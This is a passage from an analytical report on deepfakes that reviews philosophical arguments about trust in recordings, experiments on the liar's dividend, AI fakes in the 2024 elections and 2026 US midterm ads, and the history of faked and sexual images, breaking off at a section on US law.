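Philosophers have argued about this question in more general terms. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues in detail for pessimism about trust in recordings, and the argument doesn't depend on anyone believing a fake.

Rini starts from testimony, meaning anything we believe because somebody told us. Recordings help to make testimony more reliable, sometimes by correcting it directly. In 1974 Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, until he had to hand over a tape of himself ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. He resigned within weeks. More often, Rini thinks, recordings work indirectly, because people who might be on tape have a reason to be careful about what they say. She calls this double role an "epistemic backstop".

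In her view, recordings can do this because looking at one resembles seeing the event for oneself. For example, she saw a painting in a Berlin museum of an ancient temple at Agrigento in Sicily. She had been to Agrigento and the view looked wrong, but she couldn't say why. A photograph showed her that the painter had changed the perspective to get a better composition. A photograph can correct a painting in this way because a painting is only as reliable as the painter.

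She fears a series of "backstop crises", in which a politician disowns a damaging recording, experts argue over it for weeks, and the public splits along party lines. After enough of these, people would treat a recording like a painting, as just one person's account of what happened. Recordings could then no longer settle disputes between conflicting accounts, and public figures would have less reason to be careful.

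Why didn't this happen with Photoshop? Rini has four replies:

- Video feels more like reality than a still picture does, so finding out that it is unreliable is more of a shock.
- Machine learning lets a faker answer a challenge quickly. When a reporter accused Donald Trump's campaign manager of grabbing her arm in 2016, the campaign said that no camera had captured it. Reporters then found two videos from different angles, which was convincing because nobody expected anyone to fake such videos overnight.
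- Fakers can produce conflicting videos in such quantity that people give up trying to judge them.
- Video was available to check doubtful photographs, so evidence from photographs may have stayed usable only because people still trusted video.

The last reply amounts to a third explanation for why photographs stayed trusted after Photoshop, which is that people could check them against video. This is worrying because, if it is right, the Photoshop case is no guide to what happens when video itself becomes doubtful. But newspaper photographs earned their reputation in the early twentieth century, when most events had no film to check them against, and that counts against this explanation. The reply about speed has grown stronger since 2020, because a second camera angle is now far easier to fake.

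Rini's claim that recordings make people more careful is hard to test. She suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, but she offers no measurement. Nixon also gave his order even though he had installed a recorder in the room.

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, describes the damage as a loss of information. Cavedon-Taylor, in *Deepfakes*, sets out the definition Fallis uses, which comes from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal *R* carries the information that *S* if

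Pr(*R* | *S*) > Pr(*R* | not *S*),

and it carries more information the more the first probability exceeds the second. The stripes of a coral snake, for instance, are a sign of venom. If harmless king snakes with similar stripes become common, the coral snake is as venomous as ever, but its stripes are a worse guide.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the loss could be. Suppose a video of a minister taking a bribe has a 50% chance of appearing if the minister took one and a 0.1% chance if not. The video is then 500 times likelier if the bribe happened, and a viewer who initially thought the bribe 10% likely should end up about 98% sure of it. If cheap deepfakes raise the 0.1% to 5%, the video is only 10 times likelier if the bribe happened, and the same viewer should end up about 53% sure, even if the video is genuine. Fallis said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019)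 that if deepfakes were cheap and easy to make, videos would be no more useful as evidence "than a drawing".

The arithmetic is right, but the probability of a fake depends on where the video appears. Anyone can post a forged bribery video from an anonymous account, but the evening news has staff who could lose their jobs for airing one, so the 0.001 might hardly change there. Fallis's formula also gives what viewers ought to believe, and actual viewers may keep believing too much or start believing too little. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, disputes both Fallis and Rini, partly because he doubts that deepfake technology is well suited to producing believable political misinformation.

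Habgood-Coote objects to the idea that watching a video was ever like seeing an event for oneself. He compares watching a video to reading a thermometer. Someone reading a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, rather than on any one person's word. Viewers likewise rely on a practice of filming, editing and publishing whose norms people mostly follow. Deceptive deepfakes break those norms, as misleading cuts and false captions already did, and make the practice somewhat less reliable. The practice survived routine faking in the 1880s, so anyone who argues that deepfakes must destroy it has to explain why the earlier faking didn't.

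Of the three accounts, this one best explains what has happened so far. It is weaker as a forecast, because a practice that has survived a lot of cheating might not survive much more. It also applies better to press photographers, who can be expelled from their profession, than to the strangers with phones who now supply much of the footage people see.

Part of Habgood-Coote's reassurance is also out of date. In 2023 he called most deepfakes "superbly janky". He described a 2022 fake of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, whose head sat off-centre on his neck, and said that making a deepfake took a large set of images, knowledge of the software's quirks and a lot of computing power. The technology has since overcome all these limits. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) quotes viewers who forgot that the clips they were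 watching came from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. "Genuinely forgot I was watching Sora and thought this was real," one wrote. Such comments can't show how often viewers are fooled, but nobody would have written them about the Zelensky video. Habgood-Coote allowed that the technology might improve, and his argument about norms doesn't depend on deepfakes being bad, but norms now have to sustain trust in recordings without the help of poor-quality fakes.

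### Does crying "fake" work?

Rini's crises begin when someone disowns a genuine recording. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the benefit of such a false denial the liar's dividend. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar’s Dividend* explains their theory that these denials become more persuasive as people learn more about realistic deepfakes. Warnings about deepfakes may therefore help liars.

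People disowned recordings before most of the public had heard of deepfakes. In 2017 Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called tapes of his derogatory remarks "phony, engineered", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a Japanese finance official confronted with a recording of himself harassing a reporter, said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only ever heard it through his own body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon had to resign.

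Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In three of the experiments, all participants read about the scandal, while in the other two they were randomly assigned to read a transcript or watch the video.

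In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or one of two false denials written by the researchers. One denial suggested that nobody can tell what is true these days. The other blamed political opponents and called on supporters to support the politician. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

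Both denials worked against a written report. Across the pooled experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations and the appeal to supporters raised it by 0.21, which political psychologists would consider small to medium effects. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response opposed the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a denial. Even members of the opposing party were slightly less negative about the politician after a denial.

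The denials mostly failed against video. The appeal to uncertainty, which is closest to what Chesney and Citron had in mind, did not raise support in either of the two experiments that used video. The appeal to supporters did not raise support in February 2021 but raised it by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Between the two experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, so growing awareness may explain the change. But the later experiment also used a different pool of participants and came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high.

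The third experiment, which used only written reports, provides the most important comparison for judging whether AI adds anything. Claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain "I didn't do it", a difference that could easily have been chance. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the liar's dividend may be no larger today than it has always been, though they add that plain denials may also work better than they used to.

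The conditions in these experiments favoured a liar, because the denial came straight after the scandal. When the researchers added a fact-check in one experiment, the gain from denying the scandal disappeared. On the other hand, the politicians were out of office, and popular ones still in power might do better. The wording may also have exaggerated the gap between text and video, because the politician only had to call the written story false but had to claim that someone had deepfaked the video. Most importantly, the last experiments took place in November 2022. Participants still trusted video, but they had hardly ever seen a convincing AI-made one, so the finding may no longer hold.

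### Denials outside the laboratory

The best-known recent example comes from August 2024, when Donald Trump claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd meeting her plane. *Apocalypse later?* (Jackson and Conroy, 2024) describes how the claim was disproved. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures. The crowd wasn't reflected in the side of the plane, which others had cited online as proof that it was fake, because the plane was angled away from it.

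Trump wasn't escaping blame, so this tactic differs slightly from the one Chesney and Citron described. It counts only as a documented attempt, since no one seems to have measured how many people he persuaded. It also bears on Rini's argument, because agreement among witnesses and many separate photographs settled the matter, rather than a single authoritative recording. Habgood-Coote had suggested that sources can check one another in this way even if none of them is beyond doubt. This works for a rally with thousands of people present, but not for a secret conversation with two participants and one recording.

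Doubt about a genuine video may have done more damage in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018 and dropped out of sight for months. When he appeared in a video, some opponents called it a deepfake and said he was dead. He later reappeared in person, but Rini notes that the accusation contributed to a failed coup attempt. It is hard to say how much it contributed, since a president's long unexplained absence is itself destabilising.

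*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how defendants at the International Criminal Court, like the lawyer imagined in 1985, could dispute digital evidence. A commander shown on video giving an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned the audio. The paper argues that such a claim can be useful in the proceedings even if it never convinces the judges. This is more modest, and therefore more plausible, than the 1985 scenario, in which the mere possibility of fakery kept every photograph out of court.

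One proposed defence is to have cameras attach a digital signature that a faker can't forge. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses probability to show a side effect. It defines the liar's dividend on an unsigned recording as

1 − Pr(genuine | unsigned and passed by a fake detector).

In another hypothetical example, a detector screens 1,000 recordings, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake. It catches half the fakes and never flags a genuine recording. If no cameras sign their recordings, 950 pass, including 50 fakes, so a liar can point to a 5% chance that any one of them is fake. If cameras sign 800 of the genuine recordings, only 150 unsigned recordings pass, and the same 50 fakes make up a third of them. Signing therefore protects the people who do it but makes genuine recordings from everyone else, such as a witness with an old phone, easier to dismiss.

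### Can people still tell, and do they still trust?

People were poor at spotting fakes even before the latest generators. The research review *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* cites an experiment by Köbis and colleagues in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfakes from real videos and overestimated their accuracy.

Such tests don't measure trust, though. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), for example, participants watched 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips without sound and marked each as real or AI-generated. They were looking for fakes, didn't know who had posted the clips, and saw far more fakes than a news broadcast would contain. Someone who failed the test completely could therefore still be right to believe the evening news.

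Outside the laboratory, people seem to rely on other clues. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on posts that spread deepfakes about the war in Sudan. Commenters generally distrusted the posts, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI, and another 16.4% accepted the footage and disputed only the story attached to it. Commenters mostly distrusted a post because its message clashed with their politics. They would presumably reject a genuine video for the same reason. Kelly was right that people would judge the source, but his prediction didn't cover whether they would choose their sources well.

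There is more opinion than data on trust itself, though the two opinions here are plausible. Nate Persily of Stanford told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that the main harm of AI-made media is that bad actors can dismiss something real. He also expects people to care less about the difference between real and fake. Sarah Kreps of Cornell thinks that constant vigilance is tiring and may lead people to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise.

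Schiff and colleagues found that reading a politician's false claim of misinformation once didn't lower trust in the media compared with reading no response from the politician. One claim may be too little to have an effect, and trust was already low. In the four experiments that made this comparison, between 23% and 33% of participants who saw no denial said they trusted the media. Trust in American institutions has also been declining, so a further drop wouldn't show that AI had caused it.

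Surveys that track trust in recordings, rather than in the media or government, are hard to find, so the verdict on the collapse predicted in 2018 is "not shown", which is weaker than the verdict on 1985. A useful study would show people the same genuine clips every year, some from known newsrooms and some from anonymous accounts, and ask whether they believed them. A fall in belief for only the anonymous clips would support Lopes's explanation, while a fall for the newsroom clips as well would suggest that punishing fakers had protected photographs less than he thought.

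## Did fakes change political outcomes?

John Kerry lost the 2004 presidential election, but nobody knows whether the composite photo of him with Jane Fonda reduced his vote. The effect of almost every other famous political fake is also unknown. Historians can often find out who made a fake and who published it, but they have to guess how many people acted on it.

### Precedents from 1871 to 1950

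The Paris Commune was a radical government that held the city for about two months in 1871. Eugène Appert made his montages of it after the army had crushed it, so they can't have contributed to its defeat. They may have hardened opinion against the prisoners then facing military courts, or helped to delay the general amnesty, which came only in 1880. But nobody polled the French in the 1870s, and Appert's customers had other reasons to hate the Commune. Its supporters really had shot hostages and burned public buildings, and hostile newspapers covered both at length.

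The staged films of the Spanish-American War also came too late to cause it, since they re-enacted naval battles fought in 1898 after the United States was already at war. The films may have helped to keep the war popular, but it lasted less than four months and had plenty of public support without them. There is no good record of how many viewers mistook the toy boats in the films for real warships.

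Soviet retouching had a political purpose from the start, but there were no contested elections for it to influence. The state owned the press and the archives, so it could print an altered photograph, withdraw the original and imprison anyone who objected. Some people inked over the faces of arrested officials in their own books because they feared the police would find an intact copy, so the inked books don't show whether their owners believed the official pictures. Adults who saw the photograph of Stalin without Nikolai Yezhov must often have remembered Yezhov, since he had run the secret police during the worst of the terror.

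Cases where the state controls the record therefore belong in a separate reference class. A campaign that forges a picture of its opponent has to contend with the opponent's denials, rival newspapers and the original photograph, all of which a censor can suppress. The Soviet example may be a fair guide to how a dictatorship would use generative AI, but it is nearly useless for judging whether a deepfake could decide a US Senate race.

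The 1950 Senate race in Maryland is a much closer precedent. Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator since 1927, had chaired an inquiry that dismissed Joseph McCarthy's claims about communists in the State Department. Shortly before the election, supporters of his Republican opponent, John Marshall Butler, distributed a tabloid that McCarthy's staff had helped to produce. One picture combined two unrelated photographs so that Tydings seemed to be listening closely to Earl Browder, the former leader of the American Communist Party. The caption contained the word "composite", but a reader could easily miss it.

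Butler won by about 53% to 46%, and people still cite the picture as a fake that ended a career. A Senate subcommittee investigated and condemned the campaign's methods, but it could not tell how many votes the picture had moved. Maryland's Democratic governor, William Preston Lane, was also seeking re-election on the same ballot. No faked picture showed him with a communist, yet he lost by more than Tydings did, about 57% to 43%. The comparison is imperfect because Lane had introduced an unpopular sales tax, but it suggests that Tydings was in trouble even without the picture. The tabloid also attacked Tydings's record in print, so even if the tabloid caused his defeat, the picture may have contributed little.

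These four cases can't support a base rate, because three weren't election fakes and the fourth hasn't been shown to have changed the outcome. A forecaster can conclude from them only that people have faked political pictures for a long time and that nobody has demonstrated that one decided an election.

### The elections of 2024

The evidence is much better for 2024, when many countries voted and researchers were watching for AI fakes. That January, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world and said that AI was making it worse.

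In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed all 78 entries in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. For each entry, they judged whether the person using AI had meant to deceive anyone. If so, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

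Thirty-nine of the 78 cases showed no deceptive intent. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they apparently just wanted better material. A Californian candidate with laryngitis typed messages for a clone of his own voice to read to voters, and told them he was doing this. Venezuelan journalists had AI avatars present the news to protect themselves from government reprisals. The 39 cases also included some harmful ones, in which chatbots gave voters wrong answers about elections, though nobody had set them up to mislead people.

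The other 39 cases were deceptive. Four were financial scams that used fake politicians, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception in the database. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that each of the 39 could have been reproduced without AI for a few hundred dollars at most. One video starred a hired actor, and WIRED had listed it as AI by mistake.

Cheap fakes were also far more common. The News Literacy Project, an American educational organisation, found seven cheap fakes for every AI-generated one in the misinformation it documented about the US election. For one Indian fact-checker the ratio was about ten to one, and in Bangladesh it was more than twenty to one. Some of these fakes took very little work. The Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi had said his opponent Narendra Modi would not win, and someone cut the word "not". Someone else slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris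 so that she seemed to slur her words.

Such ratios count items without considering how many people saw them. One deepfake that reaches ten million people could matter more than twenty miscaptioned photographs that reach a thousand each. The ratios also cover only the fakes that someone caught, and a good deepfake is harder to catch than a crude edit. The German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, compiled a second list, described in *Spitting Images Topline Data and Findings*, which covers a slightly longer period and has 133 election deepfakes from 30 countries. It concluded that 39% of the elections it followed had seen a significant deepfake campaign. That sounds much worse than the WIRED figures, although 133 is still a small number for so many elections.

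The cost estimates are convincing for individual fakes from 2024. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a recorded call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice asked them not to vote. An impersonator could have recorded the same message. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million, and it enforces its rules on such calls whether or not the caller uses AI. But an impersonator might have refused the job or talked to a reporter, and the cost estimates leave out both risks. An estimate for one fake also doesn't show what happens when someone wants ten thousand different ones.

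### Are demand and distribution the real limits?

If the fakes were already easy to make, making them easier shouldn't change much. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that distribution and demand are more important limits. Generative AI doesn't make distribution easier. On the demand side, people look for information that fits what they already think, and they examine it less closely when they find it.

A voter who already considers Harris unfit for office may accept the slowed-down clip of her at a glance and pass it on. One of her supporters will look for a reason to reject it, and better video quality probably won't change his mind. The main audience for political falsehoods is therefore a fairly small group of partisans who have already decided how to vote. They had plenty of false material before generative AI, and a thousand new fakes would compete for the same attention. If this is right,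 even a large improvement in the technology should have little effect on elections.

The argument explains why crude fakes do so well, which a theory based on realism can't. It has some gaps, though. Changing people's minds is only one way to influence an election, and the New Hampshire call was an attempt to keep people at home. It also borrowed the voice of a politician whom many of its targets already supported. A message like that doesn't have to overcome partisan suspicion, because the listener believes it comes from their own side. (The listener does have to believe that the president has rung them personally to tell them not to vote, which is a lot to ask.)

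Kapoor and Narayanan add that their analysis fits best where two polarised parties have similar means of reaching voters, so demand is already saturated. This describes American presidential elections well, but it may not describe a country where one party controls most of the media, or a local race in which voters haven't heard of either candidate.

In the first days of a war, demand for real footage can also exceed supply, because people badly want to see what is happening. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking unit, reported that the three most-viewed fake videos it had found together had over 100 million views. But views measure only exposure, and nobody seems to have measured whether these fakes changed anyone's support for the war.

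### Would a more realistic fake persuade more people?

The political scientists Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested whether video deceives people better than older formats do. In the first of two experiments in their autumn 2020 survey of 5,724 Americans, some respondents saw a deepfake of Senator Elizabeth Warren in a scandal the researchers had invented. Others read a report of the scandal or heard an audio recording of it. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed the scandal had happened, but the text and audio deceived people about as often.

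Judging by those comparison groups, most of the deception seems to have come from the false story, and the video added little. Without them, the experiment would have produced an alarming result without showing how much the video itself contributed. In the second experiment, respondents had to tell real clips of politicians from deepfakes. Party loyalty strongly affected how they judged the real clips, which they were more likely to call fake when their own side looked bad, but it had little effect on how they judged the deepfakes.

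Schiff and colleagues found that politicians' denials work better against a written report than against a video. These results may differ because Warren never got to reply. Perhaps video adds much to an accusation only when someone contests it. If so, the Barari experiments understate what a deepfake can do in a real campaign, where the target would answer. Repeating them with a denial added would be an easy test, but it would also need new fakes, since deepfakes from 2020 look poor beside what anyone could make in 2026.

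Voters can believe in a scandal without changing their vote. Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that attempts at mass persuasion mostly fail to change votes, whatever technology people use. Voters already have party loyalties, often formed in their youth, and friends, incomes and grievances that matter more to them than an advertisement. New information tends to change their beliefs only slightly, and the change seldom lasts.

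The field experiments they review support this fairly well. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and found that the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. They then ran nine more and got the same result. Another team removed political ads from Facebook and Instagram users' feeds for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election and found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. In a third study, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters changed turnout only slightly.

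Simon and Altay conclude that people greatly overestimated the influence of generative AI on the elections of 2023 and 2024, and that politicians' willingness to lie mattered far more. They limit the claim to broadly democratic countries, so it doesn't cover authoritarian states that fake images as the Soviet Union did. They had taken this view in 2023, before most of the votes, which counts in their favour. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that there would be no misinformation apocalypse. But this means the best-known assessments of 2024 come from people who were judging their own forecasts.

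An average effect of zero is also compatible with small effects that occasionally matter. The economists Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti compared neighbouring counties that received different numbers of television ads because they belonged to different broadcast markets. They estimated that in the presidential elections from 2004 to 2012, a one-standard-deviation advantage in advertising shifted the margin between the candidates by about half a percentage point. The ads seemed to work mainly by changing which party's supporters turned out.

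Half a point is irrelevant in most elections. But suppose that four million people vote and the winner leads by half a point, or 20,000 votes. If 10,001 of the winner's voters had switched sides, the result would have been different, and that is one voter in 400. So "ads barely persuade anyone" and "an ad could decide a very close race" can both be true. Someone who forecasts that fakes won't transform elections is making a much safer bet than someone who forecasts that no fake will ever decide one. (All these figures concern ordinary ads, which are the same for everyone; a chatbot that argued with likely Trump voters one at a time did about four times better, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.)

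### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

Most of the fakes in the 2024 databases were cheap, and many of their makers relied on other people to share them. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns paid to show synthetic media to voters. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads. It published its first total in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and its second in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the third.

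| Date in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | From Republican or conservative sponsors | With an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 48% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of ads | 31% of ads |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads | 27% of ads |

For the 2024 elections, the project had found less than $50,000 in spending to promote AI-generated ads. For the midterms, the total had reached $187 million by 12 November 2026, and groups affiliated with the Republicans accounted for 90% of the ads (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, crediting the journalism institute Poynter).

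The growth was real but probably smaller than the totals indicate. In May the project relied mostly on news reports and on searches for ads with an AI disclaimer, and its own coders had only just begun looking. By September they were flagging suspicious ads themselves. The ads found through this extra searching would tend to be unlabeled, so the fall in disclosure from 48% to 27% may be partly an effect of the change in method. Coders may still miss ads that use AI only for a background or a voiceover, so all the totals are minimums.

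"AI ads" is also a much wider category than deepfakes. It includes any ad partly generated or enhanced with AI, and some of these don't fabricate anyone's actions. As of May, AI ads accounted for only about 1% of the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor.

The spending on these ads supports one part of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument, that distribution is the expensive part. Showing the 220 ads cost $137 million, or about $620,000 each. If filming a similar scene with actors would have cost $50,000, AI would have saved the sponsor less than a tenth of what it spent on airtime. But well-funded campaigns could easily afford the airtime, so its cost limited them much less than it limits someone with an anonymous account and no budget.

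### The ads about James Talarico

The best-known examples came from Texas, where the Democrat James Talarico was running for the Senate against the Republican attorney general, Ken Paxton. A Republican group called Citizens for Sanity spent six figures on a campaign with a deepfake of Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever* (Rahmanan, 2026) describes a Paxton ad that shows Talarico at a desk, rewriting the Book of Genesis to include six genders and illustrating it with a portrait of himself wearing a crown.

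Both ads are deepfakes, but few viewers are likely to take either for genuine footage. They resemble political cartoons, and Kapoor and Narayanan would presumably have classed at least the song as parody. But a viewer who laughs at the crown may still think that Talarico holds the views the ad mocks.

Talarico evidently worried more about the accusations than about the fake footage. Shuham (2026) describes his reply in the Washington Post story *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. He walks through a warehouse full of televisions playing the attack ads and says that he isn't a member of the Chinese Communist Party and doesn't support sex-change surgery for children. He didn't need to tell anyone the footage was fake. Another of his ads was labeled "Made by humans, not AI", which made his opponents' methods a separate issue.

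Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, suggested in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a synthetic ad can have an emotional impact even on voters who recognise it as synthetic. This is plausible, so the usual test of whether people can spot a fake may be the wrong one for this kind of advertising. But a drawn cartoon or an actor in a wig could have the same impact. To show that AI added something, a study would have to compare the synthetic ad with these other versions, as Barari and colleagues did with video and text.

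Before the election, strategists and experts told The Express Tribune (2026) that the ads appeared to be effective, but Sarah Kreps of Cornell University thought Paxton was taking an unnecessary risk and would have done better to quote Talarico's real words. Her view is consistent with a poll that Shuham cites, in which about nine in ten of the 1,568 likely voters called it "completely unacceptable" to make a video of an opponent saying something they never said.

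However, voters can punish a sponsor for using AI only if they notice it, and most of these ads had no disclaimer. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* describes research in which a disclaimer made people more suspicious of an ad's message, even when the ad contained no AI. Sponsors therefore had a reason to leave disclaimers out wherever the law allowed. But Brennen, a researcher, told Jackson (2026) that voters typically don't notice such labels. Both can be right, because people in a study pay closer attention to ads than people who see them during a break in a football game.

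Some ads may not have been meant to persuade voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates, from the experience of one mayoral campaign, that such videos mainly please online influencers who already support the candidate, which brings the candidate followers and donations. An ad that raised a lot of money this way would be a success for the campaign even if it changed no votes, and researchers who looked only at votes would miss that success.

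### Why a lost race doesn't settle it

Talarico won, and Republicans, who had paid for most of the AI ads, lost heavily up and down the ballot. A post-election report for NPR, Javaid (2026), was headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. The election results alone can't establish that the ads didn't sway voters, but that conclusion may well be correct, and it agrees with what the field experiments would lead one to expect.

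The effect of the ads on Talarico's vote is

effect = his share of the vote with the ads − his share if they had never run.

We know the candidate's actual vote share, but not the share he would have won without the ads. Suppose, using invented figures, that he won 52%. If he would have won 54% without the ads, they lowered his share by two points; if he would have won 51%, they raised it by one. He won in either case, so we can't infer from his victory whether the ads hurt or helped him.

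The same reasoning applies when the target loses. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, faced an AI-generated ad that showed him holding hands with two left-wing congresswomen and checking into a hotel with them. He told The Washington Times (2026) that its makers were hoping older people wouldn't realise it was AI. The next day he lost his primary. His loss could be explained without the deepfake, because his challenger had Donald Trump's endorsement and advertisers spent $33 million on the contest, nearly a third of it in the final week.

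Slovakia's election of September 2023 is probably the most famous case. Two days before the vote, a fake recording circulated in which the leader of a liberal party, Michal Šimečka, seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party came second, with about 18% of the vote to the winner's 23%. The evidence that the recording changed the result is no better than the evidence about Tydings, though many articles have presented this as the first election that a deepfake swung. By the same reasoning, the Texas case would prove that deepfakes don't work.

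Counting wins and losses across many races would be of limited help in measuring the ads' effect. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, so comparing candidates who used them with candidates who didn't would mostly compare Republicans with Democrats, in a very bad year for Republicans. Comparing only Republicans could also mislead, because campaigns spend most on attacks where they fear losing, and a candidate in a safe seat may run none. The candidates with the most AI ads would then win less often even if the ads had no effect.

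The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 elections* (2026) reports that advertisers spent over $112 million in the Texas Senate race between 8 and 27 September alone, with more than four-fifths of it coming from outside groups. A sponsor that hadn't made a deepfake of Talarico would probably have run some other attack on him in the same slot, so the deepfake should be compared with an ordinary attack ad. If the two work equally well, AI has changed only the look of the campaign.

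### What evidence would settle it

A campaign could measure a deepfake's effect by experiment. Many of the 2026 ads ran on internet-connected televisions, where advertisers can choose which households see each ad. The campaign could randomly assign households to three groups that would see the deepfake, the same accusation with a narrator and ordinary photographs, or an unrelated ad. Comparing the first group with the third would show the ad's total effect, and comparing the first with the second would show how much the deepfake added.

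Measuring the outcome is harder. State records show who voted, so researchers can check turnout exactly, but the ballot is secret and they would have to ask people whom they voted for. They would also have to ask a great many people. For a race that is roughly even, the number needed in each group to have a good (80%) chance of detecting an effect is about

n ≈ 4 / d²,

where *d* is the difference in vote share between the groups. To detect a shift of a quarter of a percentage point, which is the one voter in 400 from the earlier example, *d* is 0.0025 and each group needs about 640,000 people. A poll of 1,500 people split into two groups could reliably detect only a difference of about seven points, which is far more than anyone should expect from an ad. Many small studies could therefore report "no significant effect" of deepfakes even if deepfakes were deciding close races.

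Spenkuch and Toniatti compared neighbouring counties in different television markets using official election results, so they did not need a survey. Using their method to study deepfakes would require data on where each AI ad ran and how often. Deepfakes would also have to make up a large share of the advertising in some markets and very little in others, or their effect would be undetectable among the other ads.

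No such study of the 2026 ads seems to have appeared by early December, so it has not been shown that they changed any result. Some campaigns may have run private tests, but they have little reason to publish the results. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns are still learning how to use AI in ads and have much left to try. If they are right, even a careful study of 2026 would mostly measure the effects of early attempts, and forecasters would have to allow for that before applying its results to 2028.

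## Did sexual fakes and blackmail become common?

People whom sexual fakes have humiliated or frightened are much easier to find than politicians who provably lost an election because of a fake. People were making sexual fakes well over a century before generative AI, so this harm is a good test of how much forecasters can learn from the older technologies.

### The record before AI

In 1891 a report from Chicago described the arrest of a "gang of scamps" who sold fake nude pictures of society women. In 1905 another gang threatened to circulate "indecent trick photographs for the purposes of blackmail". Pessimists Archive's *The 1912 War on Fake Photos* quotes both reports and mentions a 1936 plot to blackmail opera stars.

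The evidence for these cases is limited. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* reproduces three newspaper clippings about blackmail and fake images, but a report of an arrest shows only what the police alleged. A few clippings also can't show how common the crime was, and many women probably kept quiet because complaining would have drawn attention to the picture. But the clippings suggest that by 1905 people had already thought of making money from sexual fakes both by selling them to strangers and by threatening their subjects.

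In the 1990s, hobbyists used Photoshop to put actresses' faces on nude bodies. They traded the results on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, and on websites that called them "celebrity fakes". Most weren't trying to fool anyone or make money. They spent hours on pictures their audience knew were fake, which shows how strong the demand was.

### Why political fakes got more attention

In 1911, shops in Washington were selling tourists fake photographs of themselves with President William Taft. The next year, a fugitive wanted for human trafficking was found to have one, which he had reportedly used to win his victims' trust. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had reportedly found a picture of himself with someone he had never met, then introduced the 1912 bill against fake photographs. Anyone who made, sold or showed a fake photograph of a person without permission would have faced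 up to six months in prison or a fine of up to $1,000.

The bill would have banned fake nudes too. But according to Pessimists Archive, its supporters never mentioned the cases of blackmail and fake nudes, and the bill never passed the Senate.

Much the same happened with deepfakes. The word comes from pornography, and in 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornographic. Even so, much of the public debate was about elections and the collapse of trust.

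One likely reason is that senators and political journalists can easily imagine being targeted by a political fake. A forged speech also seems to threaten everyone, while a forged nude seems like one woman's private misfortune. And if people assume fakes do harm by deceiving, a picture that everybody knows is fake will seem harmless. Habgood-Coote objected to this emphasis in 2023, arguing that deepfakes are a social problem and that the debate should focus on misogyny and other abuse of marginalised groups.

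### What US law covered

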